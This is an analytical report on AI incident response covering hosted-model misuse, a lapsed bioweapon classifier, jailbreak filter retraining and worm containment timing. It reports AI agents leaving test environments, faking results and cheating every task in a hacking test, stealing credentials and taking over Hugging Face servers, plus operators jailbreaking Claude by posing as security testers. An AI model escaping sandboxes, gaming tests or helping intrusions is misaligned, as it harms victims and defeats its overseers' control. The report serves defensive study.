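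METR has since called on AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Anthropic and Meta disclosed only after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

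## Misuse of hosted AI models, 2025 and 2026: what a provider can see and switch off

At Hugging Face, the company that owned the agents also ran them. When a customer misuses a hosted model, the provider has less information. It sees the requests and the model's answers but usually not the victim's network, and it has to guess what the customer intends. But by closing one account, the provider can end the model's part in attacks on many targets at once, which no victim can do.

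### The espionage case of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The company investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

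The group's software divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at peak making several requests a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Two examples show how little of their time this took:

| Stage | Model's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
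| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

At those rates, one operator could supervise 20 or more such operations at a time.

The operators got past Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Each task also looked legitimate on its own. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic does not date the start of the campaign, so the time to detection is unknown, and the ten days cover only the investigation.

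One copy of Claude that took three to ten hours to break in and copy a database could do so 24 to 80 times in ten days. The real number must have been far lower, since few of the break-ins succeeded and some accounts closed early. Claude also slowed the group down by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

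Closing the accounts could not undo what the group had already done. There were signs that it had handed lasting access to other teams, and only the victims could remove that access.

### Malware rebuilt after every detection

A Russian espionage group used Claude to keep its malware ahead of antivirus software, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its findings consistent with public reports that link GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military.

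AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, and the new version went onto disposable servers for use against victims. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Some of the malware stopped security updates on the victim's machine, so new detection signatures would not have reached it.

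Anthropic observed the group using Claude to find, change and redeploy malware that security products had flagged. It does not report how often this happened or how long a rebuild took, and says only that such attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

A simple calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose security companies need D hours to recognise a new version, and the attackers need C hours to notice and replace it. Security products then recognise the version in use for a fraction C/(C + D) of the time. Take five hours for D, roughly what antivirus companies needed in the large outbreaks of 2005:

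| Attackers replace the malware within | Share of time it is recognised |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% |
| 1 day | 83% |
| 1 hour | 17% |

Faster signatures have limited benefit. If the attackers need an hour and a signature also takes an hour, the malware is still unrecognised half the time. Espionage malware reaches few machines, so D is probably much longer than five hours and the shares are probably lower.

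The same report gives firmer timings for criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment. In one case, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A provider that took ten days to investigate would have closed the accounts long after the theft.

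### Malware that queries a model as it runs

GTG-20006 used Claude to build and manage its malware, so malware already on a victim's machine could presumably keep running after Anthropic closed the accounts. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL depend more on access to a model, because they query one from the infected machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described such tools as a new phase in the misuse of AI.

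SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour. That is slower than Storm, though the changes can go deeper than repacking. Larsen, in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, describes PROMPTFLUX as experimental. The Russian-linked group APT28, however, used PROMPTSTEAL in real operations. According to Particle.news' *Google Reports AI-Powered Malware in the Wild That Morphs Mid-Attack*, PROMPTSTEAL attacked Ukrainian targets and queried a model hosted on Hugging Face for one-line Windows commands, so the commands did not have to be in the file, where a scanner might have found them.

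Particle.news also reports that Google revoked PROMPTFLUX's access to Gemini. Without a model, a copy can no longer rewrite itself, so an ordinary signature for its last form should keep detecting it. By revoking access once, the provider affects every infected machine, including those whose owners don't know about the infection.

Network owners can also look for machines that contact a model without an obvious reason. Such contact is weaker evidence of malware than it would have been a few years ago, because so much ordinary software now contacts models too.

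Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* reports that Google called this kind of malware "still nascent". A malware author who loses access to one provider can switch to another or run an open-weight model on a rented server. Defenders could block that server like any other that controls malware, but they would have to find it first.

### Eleven months without a filter

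Part of Anthropic's safeguards was switched off for eleven months, so about 50,000 people, unlike the espionage groups, did not have to get around them.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check what passes between a user and a model, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its risk report of 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*,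 give the same figures.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts and couldn't tell whether the filter was off or had found nothing. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger as very low. It has since changed that rating to low.

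After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during those months.

| Conversations that Sonnet 5 rated high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards | 378 |
| Others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the conversations that mattered.

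Anthropic also argues that the conversations were mostly short, whereas a would-be weapon maker would need help over weeks. Zvi is less sure, because someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in a single exchange. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concludes from the episode that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Eleven months is far longer than any delay in the Hugging Face incident, although in this case there was no known attack to stop. In a second failure on the same platforms, the response itself accounted for very little of the delay. Contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives a program access to a provider's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic learned of this from an outside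 tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic could search for past misuse only because it still had the conversations. For its most capable models, it is now moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for customers who previously had none stored. According to ai.rud.is, it is doing this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as in the espionage case. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. If it had deleted data from the contractors' platforms after 30 days, it could have searched only about an eleventh of the period.

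### Retraining a filter on a few examples

A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Defences that researchers had presented as robust have fallen within hours of release, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed answering new jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to stop all of them in advance. Their best method works like this:

1. The provider finds a successful jailbreak in its records.
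2. A language model writes variations that apply the same trick to other harmful requests, in up to 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.
3. The provider trains its filter on the original, the variations and a set of harmless requests.
4. It adjusts the filter's threshold to keep refusals at their previous rate.

The researchers tested this on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with six types of jailbreak. One type encoded the harmful request, another approached the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation, and a third filled the prompt with examples of a model obeying. After the filter was given one example of each type, the success rate of new attacks of those types fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests barely increased.

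Without the variations, 12 per cent of attacks in the two groups combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the full set was used.

The remaining 1.3 per cent matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1.3 per cent chance of getting past the filter, at least one of 100 will succeed 73 per cent of the time. If the provider closes the account after ten failures, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks a prompt once will usually block it again, but a retrained filter still works better when the provider limits the number of attempts.

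Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered, and did not measure how long it would take to find the first example. They wrote the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the new filter and looked for a way around it. They acknowledge that a fast response is not enough when a single answer can do serious harm.

Anthropic now looks for new jailbreaks by running more powerful classifiers on past conversations, paying outsiders who report jailbreaks, and hiring companies to watch public forums and black markets. Zvi concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, which suggests that the company's own search misses many of them.

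Providers also retrain filters that block too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its rules on permitted content with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version still generally blocks harmful requests but lets through many more harmless ones.

### How this differs from a virus signature

One of the five methods that Peng and colleagues tested closely resembled a traditional signature. A model wrote text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks, and the system blocked any prompt that fitted them. These patterns cut the success of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect against altered versions than the retrained filter did. Antivirus companies had the same problem with Storm, and they too turned to features that different copies shared. Generating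 the 1,000 variations goes further, because the defender produces the altered copies before the attacker does.

A provider also avoids the delay between finishing a signature and protecting a machine, because a new filter protects every customer as soon as the provider installs it. A faulty filter takes effect just as quickly and can shut out legitimate users, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused to read their logs, but the provider can reverse it without anyone repairing crashed machines.

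AV-Test measured how quickly antivirus companies responded to new malware, but nobody seems to publish comparable figures for how long AI providers take to put a working filter in place after a new jailbreak appears.

### What a provider can switch off

| Measure | What it stops | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Prompts similar to a known jailbreak | Find a different kind of jailbreak |
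| Closing an account | All requests from that account | Open or steal another |
| Revoking an API key | All use of that key | Steal another |
| Rate limit | Large numbers of requests from one account | Spread them over many accounts |
| Restricted release | Use by people the provider has not approved | Use an approved customer's access |
| Withdrawing the model | All use of it through the provider | Switch to another model |

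Closing accounts works badly against anyone who can open thousands. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, to collect answers for training their own models. That is about 850 requests a day per account. A busy programmer's agent might well send as many, so a rate limit strict enough to stop the operators could also block paying customers.

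Stolen keys are even harder to spot, because the requests appear to come from a real customer. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases the provider has to revoke the key and warn its owner, who may need the same account for ordinary work.

Restricting a release prevents some misuse from the start. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, while Fable 5, the same model with broader filters, is open to everyone. But the contractors who reached Mythos Preview got around a similar restriction with a key they were not supposed to have. Withdrawing a model altogether is the most thorough step, but also the most disruptive, because every legitimate user loses access too.

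These measures work only on requests that pass through the provider's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account or key to run it, can leave out any separate filter, and holds the only record of what the model did.

An attacker whose account is closed may therefore lose only the difference in quality between that model and its replacement. Anthropic points out that public tools such as PentAGI already reproduce much of the software that the Chinese group built around Claude in 2025, and an attacker who has such software can connect it to another model. The size of the difference in quality is disputed. ai.rud.is gives the opinion, without a test, that the open-weight GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. Copying a model, as Alibaba's operators attempted, could narrow any gap because the copy can gain the original's skills without its safeguards. If the copy's developer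 then publishes it, Anthropic cannot switch it off.

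## The response times that AI incidents would require

The table compares the speed of the attack in eight cases with the actual response and the response that would have prevented most of the harm.

| Case | Speed of the attack | Detection and containment | Fix | Response that would have sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | Next victim in 33 to 53 minutes | Scattered blocks the same day; the worm stopped itself after 14 hours | Most machines patched after 16 days | 20 minutes for host isolation, 2 hours for content filtering |
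| Slammer, 2003 | Next victim in 9 to 14 seconds | Filters within an hour, after nearly all infections | Patch available six months earlier | 9 to 14 seconds for isolation, 1 to 1½ minutes for filtering |
| Storm, 2007 | New copy of the file as often as every minute | Many scanners had a signature the same day | No single fix | Under a minute, for a signature that matches one copy |
| Conficker, 2008 | New version 4 to 35 days after a defensive move | Domain names blocked 78 days after version A began contacting them | Nearly a million machines still infected after six years | Any time before the author used the names |
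| WannaCry, 2017 | Next victim in 1 hour 44 minutes | Stopped by luck after 7 hours | Patch available 59 days earlier | 1 hour 44 minutes for isolation |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Break-in and copied database in 3 to 10 hours | Time to detection unknown; accounts closed over ten days | Left to the victims | Under 3 hours |
| Toronto worm, 2026 | 33 hours or less per generation | No defenders | None attempted | Under 33 hours for isolation, perhaps under 7 |
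| Hugging Face, 2026 | Stolen credentials shared after 26 minutes | 58 hours at Hugging Face, nearly 12 days at OpenAI | About a third of the infrastructure rebuilt | 26 minutes to keep the credentials from other agents, 11 hours to keep agents from running commands |

Conficker's defenders came closest to keeping up, mainly because its author was slow. WannaCry spread for about four times as long as isolation would have allowed. Hugging Face's response took about five times too long to keep the agents from running commands on its servers.

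### A limit for an AI worm

To stop a worm, host isolation has to be faster than the generation interval. Guan and colleagues do not report that interval for the Toronto worm, but their results allow an estimate. The worm's longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations in seven days, so each step in it took at most

168 hours / 5.1 ≈ 33 hours

on average. In the runs that reached seven generations, it took 24 hours or less.

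The epidemic equation gives nearly the same answer. If the worm starts on one of 33 machines and reaches half of the machines after 120 hours, then 1/β = 120 / ln 32, or about 35 hours. The agreement is partly luck, because infections in Toronto rose at a steady rate instead of following the equation's curve.

That steady rate points to a stricter limit on response time. If the worm infected a new machine about every seven hours from the start, the first copy, working alone, needed only about seven hours to infect its first victim. Later copies were slower because the easiest targets were already infected, the copies shared a fixed pool of processors, and each copy reserved its target so that no other would attack the same machine. On a large network with many easy targets, every copy might be as fast as the first.

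| Speed compared with Toronto | Isolation limit, from the generations | Isolation limit, from the steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 33 hours | 7 hours |
| 10 times faster | 3 hours 18 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |

At a hundred times the Toronto speed, the first estimate falls to 20 minutes, the limit for Code Red. The model that Palisade Research sent from server to server has already achieved part of that speedup under easier conditions. It took about 54 minutes per step, 37 times faster than 33 hours.

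These limits are order-of-magnitude estimates from one small, undefended network on which every machine was vulnerable. They would be about five times as long if only one in five machines were vulnerable, and could be far shorter if the worm found an administrator's password early.

Defenders also need to respond well before the generation interval ends. If they isolate each infected machine after a fraction r of the interval, it infects r others on average, and an outbreak that starts on one machine ends with about 1/(1 − r) infected. That is ten machines if r is 0.9 and two if r is 0.5. A reasonable target is therefore half the interval, which is about 16 hours at Toronto speed, 100 minutes at ten times that speed and 10 minutes at a hundred times.

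Speed does not help with machines that defenders overlook. Suppose they isolate most infected machines after half an interval but miss one in ten, which stays active for five intervals. The average machine then infects

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95

others, and the outbreak barely dies out. If they miss one in eight, the figure is 1.06 and the outbreak grows. In Toronto, one copy that the researchers missed was enough to restart the worm.

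Defenders can also misjudge an outbreak by looking at only one kind of machine. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example with two classes of AI agent that can pass harmful instructions to each other. Within either class alone, the instructions would die out. Because each class also reinfects the other, each generation of infections is 1.092 times as large as the last. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can save to permanent storage lowers the factor to 0.381, so the fifth generation is less than 1 per cent of the original size. Matsuoka chose the numbers for illustration, but the Toronto worm also had two classes of host, since machines without a suitable processor relied on those that had one. A security team that counted infections only among its office computers could conclude too early that it was containing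 the worm.

### Harm that grows by the hour

An intruder who uses a hosted model does not need to infect anything, so there is no response time below which the attack dies out. Harm grows roughly with the number of actions the intruder takes. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in 34 hours, or about one every 51 minutes. A provider that closed their accounts after 17 hours instead of 34 would have spared about half the victims. At the same rate, the attackers would reach about 280 organisations during a ten-day investigation, if they did not run out of targets.

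For a single victim, the harm comes in steps. The same criminals took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours, and a provider that acted in the fourth hour would have been too late to prevent the takeover. It is therefore reasonable to require providers to respond to misuse of a hosted model within three hours of the first hostile request. Attackers used to need longer because people had to do the work. Guan and colleagues note that in the 2025 espionage case, people had to step in at only four to six important points in each campaign.

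The provider has an advantage over the victim because it receives the requests before they have any effect. But if operators split an attack into innocent-looking tasks, much of the three hours can pass before a pattern emerges.

A developer's own agents can be even faster. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions in about four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour, with 320 an hour on 11 July, the busiest day. OpenAI's new rules allow up to an hour between a finding and a pause, so at the peak rate the agents could take another 320 actions. The agents took roughly 11,000 of their recorded actions after first obtaining Hugging Face's internal data.

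A few of these actions mattered far more than the rest. The times below combine OpenAI's account with noze's, which is based on Hugging Face's records.

| Time on 11 July (UTC) | Step | Time since the first internal data |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data | |
| 05:04 | They post stolen credentials on their message board | 26 minutes |
| 16:07 | They run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours 29 minutes |
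| 19:53 | They gain full control of an underlying machine | 15 hours 15 minutes |
| 21:23 | They join that machine to the company's private network | 16 hours 45 minutes |
| 22:43 | They obtain administrator rights over several groups of servers | 18 hours 5 minutes |

OpenAI puts the first use of those rights at around midnight. A response within 11 hours would have kept the agents from running commands, and one within 18 hours would have kept them from spreading across the groups of servers.

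The agents also shared methods, so they resembled a worm that spreads a technique instead of copies of itself. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on every task in the test.

A developer can gain more time by responding to an earlier sign than by responding faster. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, just over a day before they took over the application on Modal. If OpenAI had treated forbidden internet access as a reason to stop the agents, it would have had about a day to protect the first outside victim, compared with 26 minutes to protect the credentials if it had waited for the theft at Hugging Face.

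### Dividing the time among the stages

A response time has to cover detection, decision and action. The way the time is divided below is a judgement. Detection gets the largest share because it took the longest in most of the incidents.

| Incident | Total | Detection | Decision | Action | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm at Toronto speed | 16 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | Confirm the alert and approve the isolation |
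| Worm 10 times faster | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | Approve the isolation, if on duty and already authorised |
| Worm 100 times faster | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | Automatic | 2 minutes | Check afterwards and reconnect healthy machines |
| Misuse of a hosted model | 3 hours | 2 hours | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | Decide whether to close the account |
| Developer's own agents, after a first theft | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | Automatic | 10 minutes | Decide whether to restart |

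If the seven-hour estimate for the Toronto worm is more accurate, the worm's totals fall to about three and a half hours, 22 minutes and two minutes. At ten times the Toronto speed, a person would then have hardly any time to approve anything.

Few teams have met even the longer limits. Moore and colleagues concluded from Code Red that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours, which is too slow for the 16-hour target. Alerting has improved since then, but on 19 July OpenAI still took 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert to stop the first tests. In that time, each machine infected by a worm ten times as fast as Toronto's would have infected about 1.7 others, even if the alert had come at the moment of infection. Anthropic was faster, containing the contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of an outsider's report. That response would fit within 100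 minutes only if detection took no more than ten minutes.

Action is usually the shortest stage once responders know what to cut off. OpenAI reports that the agents sent commands to captured Hugging Face servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, which the servers checked every five seconds. Hugging Face could have closed that channel almost at once by removing the dataset, but it was hard to know that the agents were using it. The agents also had other channels.

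Whether a machine should make the decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer that wrongly pauses its own test loses some computing time and can resume the test later. A company that wrongly disconnects its order system loses sales, and a hospital that makes the same mistake may lose access to patients' records. Developers therefore have less reason than most organisations to wait for a person before stopping something. People can take days to decide whether to restart a test, since nothing gets worse while it is off.

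### What reporting laws require

Laws on AI incidents also set deadlines, but these are for developers to notify the authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a duty to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers losing control of a model, if this causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026).

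| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

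The EU code helps companies comply with the AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

New York's law mostly follows California's, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists incident response among the areas where New York goes further. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to text quoted by IRMI, an insurance publisher. The last item would identify cases like OpenAI's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

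If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents already had administrator rights at Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eight days before the agents reached the internet again. But the staff on duty did not think the test needed to stop, so they would probably not have reported it to a state office. A deadline that starts at discovery does not cover the time before discovery, which was the longest stage of this incident.

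AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says the reports are meant to let governments intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. That could work for incidents that develop over weeks. A worm at Toronto speed could go through about 11 generations in 15 days, and one ten times as fast could go through seven in 24 hours. These laws also place the duty to report on developers of advanced models. A criminal who builds a worm from a downloaded model will not file a report, and the model's developer may not know the worm exists. Both states do plan to let the public report incidents, so a victim could file a report.

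California's law comes closer to containment by requiring developers to publish a safety framework that outlines their incident response systems and to review it every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Brookings mentions no maximum time for stopping a model. A developer could therefore follow its published plan, report an incident on the fifteenth day and still let its agents run for a week.

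### What AI-assisted detection has achieved

Defenders have AI too, and they know their own networks better than an intruder does. If models speed up both sides equally, the shorter limits need not favour the attacker. Hugging Face used models to detect and analyse the intrusion, which gives this argument some support. The models analysed the 17,613 actions in hours, while a person spending 30 seconds on each would have needed 147 hours.

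Neither result comes from a comparison, and no controlled trial seems to have measured how much sooner a team detects or contains an attack when a model sorts its alerts. At Hugging Face, the fast analysis mainly helped with remediation. A faster model would not have made anyone treat the early signals as urgent unless it could wake somebody up or act by itself.

AI also has to speed up the stage where most of the delay occurs. Almost all of OpenAI's delay in July came before the alert, so working faster after the alert would have saved only a few hours.

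After the incident, OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the agents' records, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company does not say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged or how soon a person would have seen the result. It reports a larger effect from prevention. In a test built after the incident, a model running with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT service could be over 100 times less likely to break into the infrastructure around it. If the same factor had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, since one agent's discovery could reach all the others through the message board.

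AI models that carry out attacks give a monitor many chances to detect them. If an AI worm takes 300 visible actions against a machine and a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of recognising each one, the monitor will detect the attack 95 per cent of the time. If the chance per action is 0.1 per cent, the detection rate falls to 26 per cent. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, but a monitor that cannot read the attacker's encoding may miss all 300 actions.

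Shorter limits also mean more false alarms from the same monitor. For example, a company might have 10,000 machines and a monitor that wrongly flags a healthy machine once in 100,000 checks. If it checks every machine twice a day, which is enough for a worm at Toronto speed, it isolates a healthy machine about once in five days. For a worm a hundred times as fast, it would have to check every eight minutes, and it would isolate 18 healthy machines a day. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would reduce that to about two a day, few enough for staff to check and reconnect by hand.

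## Which security practices carry over to AI incidents, and which do not

Defences that limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack in time carry over best to AI incidents. Defences that depend on recognising the attack lose much of their value when a model works out each attack separately. So do defences that depend on one company's control of a program, when the model runs on machines its developer does not own.

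### Practices that carry over well

Dividing a network with barriers between groups of machines makes it harder for an intruder who takes over one machine to reach the rest. NotPetya reached Maersk's wider network from a single computer in Ukraine, which a barrier around that office might have prevented. OpenAI had barriers in July 2026, and its network controls blocked a test agent that tried to reach the internet. The agent then sent its requests through the package server, which many tests could use and had its own internet access. A service that agents share therefore needs restrictions as tight as those on the agents. OpenAI is now building two separate layers of network isolation, one around each agent's closed environment and one around the whole cluster.

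Restricting credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) limits what an intruder can do with a stolen one, and revoking it stops the intruder from using it. The Toronto worm spread rapidly in the run where it found the administrators' passwords. At OpenAI, many workloads shared one credential for the package server, and on 26 June agents used it to obtain administrator rights. On 9 July agents obtained year-long tokens for the same server. Each agent should have its own credential, valid only for its task and for a short time.

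Responders also have to find anything that can create new credentials. The agents in the 19 July incident made a new administrator token from a leftover signing key, so revoking the old tokens would not have stopped them. A service can also search its public files for exposed credentials and revoke them before an attacker finds them. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site.

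Approving isolation in advance saves the time that Conficker's opponents spent persuading registries. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering whether a containment measure will last a few hours, up to two weeks, or permanently. A time limit should make advance approval easier to get, since a manager risks much less by agreeing to a two-hour disconnection than to an open-ended one. Against the fastest attacks, the advance approval has to let software isolate systems without further human approval.

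Logs that an intruder cannot alter let investigators reconstruct what happened. In the attempts at falsification that OpenAI observed, the agents never changed the logs its monitors read. AI systems need fuller logs than ordinary software. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends recording a model's instructions, prompts, exact answers, version and use of tools. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so investigators cannot recover a lost answer by asking again. The framework also warns that attackers may target AI tools that analyse logs. An attacker could plant instructions for the model to ignore certain entries, so the analysis should run in isolation.

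Tested backups are the only protective measure that Nelson and colleagues rate as high priority for incident response. A company that runs AI systems needs clean copies of its models, their instructions and any memory that agents keep between tasks. It also needs to know when a fault began, so it can restore a copy made before then. For example, restoring OpenAI's research model from a copy made late in its training would probably have brought back its habit of using the message board.

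The evidence for rehearsing a response is weaker, because none of the eight cases compares a practised team with an unpractised one. An exercise before Conficker would probably have revealed that some of ICANN's contact details for national registries were wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing a scenario every quarter and running practical drills that measure response times. Developers should include in their exercises an alert that looks like the normal result of a hacking test, since OpenAI's staff misjudged such an alert on 27 June.

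### Practices that carry over in part

Signatures still stop copies of a known attack but work poorly against code that a model rewrites for each target. However, attackers often reuse servers, accounts and stolen passwords, and defenders can share these details quickly. OpenAI and Hugging Face used such details to connect their investigations. Conversation records take longer to share because someone must first remove personal data, and the Coalition for Secure AI notes that this extra work discourages sharing.

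A patch closes one route into a system, which was enough against Code Red but would not have stopped the Toronto worm. At OpenAI, agents soon got around the repairs to the package server. Patching still slows a worm, but defenders should expect a model to look for another flaw. They should look for one too, and keep the repaired system tightly restricted while they do.

Developers can release a new model in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. However, a staged release can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000 and the first stage covers 100,000 conversations, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not appear at all. The first stage also has to include the kind of work that triggers the fault. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198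 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in, so a short trial on easy tasks might well have revealed no problem.

A group like the one that coordinated the defense against Conficker would be useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested that developers share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had just founded. A handful of companies run the strongest hosted models, so they should find it easier to agree than the 110 registries that Conficker's defenders had to approach. They would still need working contacts and permission to act on each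 other's warnings before an attack began. Such a group could not stop a model that attackers run themselves.

### Practices that fail or have no equivalent

Nobody can recall an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them. A company that rents out processors can still cut off attackers who use them, but that does not help against a worm that runs on captured processors, like the Toronto worm. A developer can withdraw a model it has kept private, though this takes work. OpenAI moved the research model's files into restricted storage, removed the copies it found elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys.

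Fixing a model's behaviour is much less certain to work than patching software. Software engineers can usually find the faulty code, change it and check that the old attack no longer works, but retraining a model may only make the behaviour rarer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed, but some still slip through.

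Testing a retrained model can set an upper bound on the remaining risk, but often not a low enough one. If the model passes 3,000 independent trials without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The message board had roughly 1,200 agents in July, and at that rate there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of that many would misbehave. The real risk could be higher, since a model may behave differently in trials than in real work. A developer should therefore keep its other barriers in place after retraining.

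One vendor's off switch is not enough to stop an attacker, who can move to another model. Defenders who depend on a single vendor are also exposed, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused to process their logs. Companies that build products on a hosted model have a similar problem if the vendor withdraws it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that those with safety-critical uses prepare a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

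### Who may stop a model, and on what evidence

A model should be easy to stop and harder to restart. O'Brien and colleagues give two precedents. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pause the line by pulling a cord. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson paused trials of Covid-19 vaccines when participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine was the cause. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to resume one of its trials. OpenAI was slow to stop its hacking test and quick to restart it. The company's new rules let responders who receive an urgent alert end the experiment themselves.

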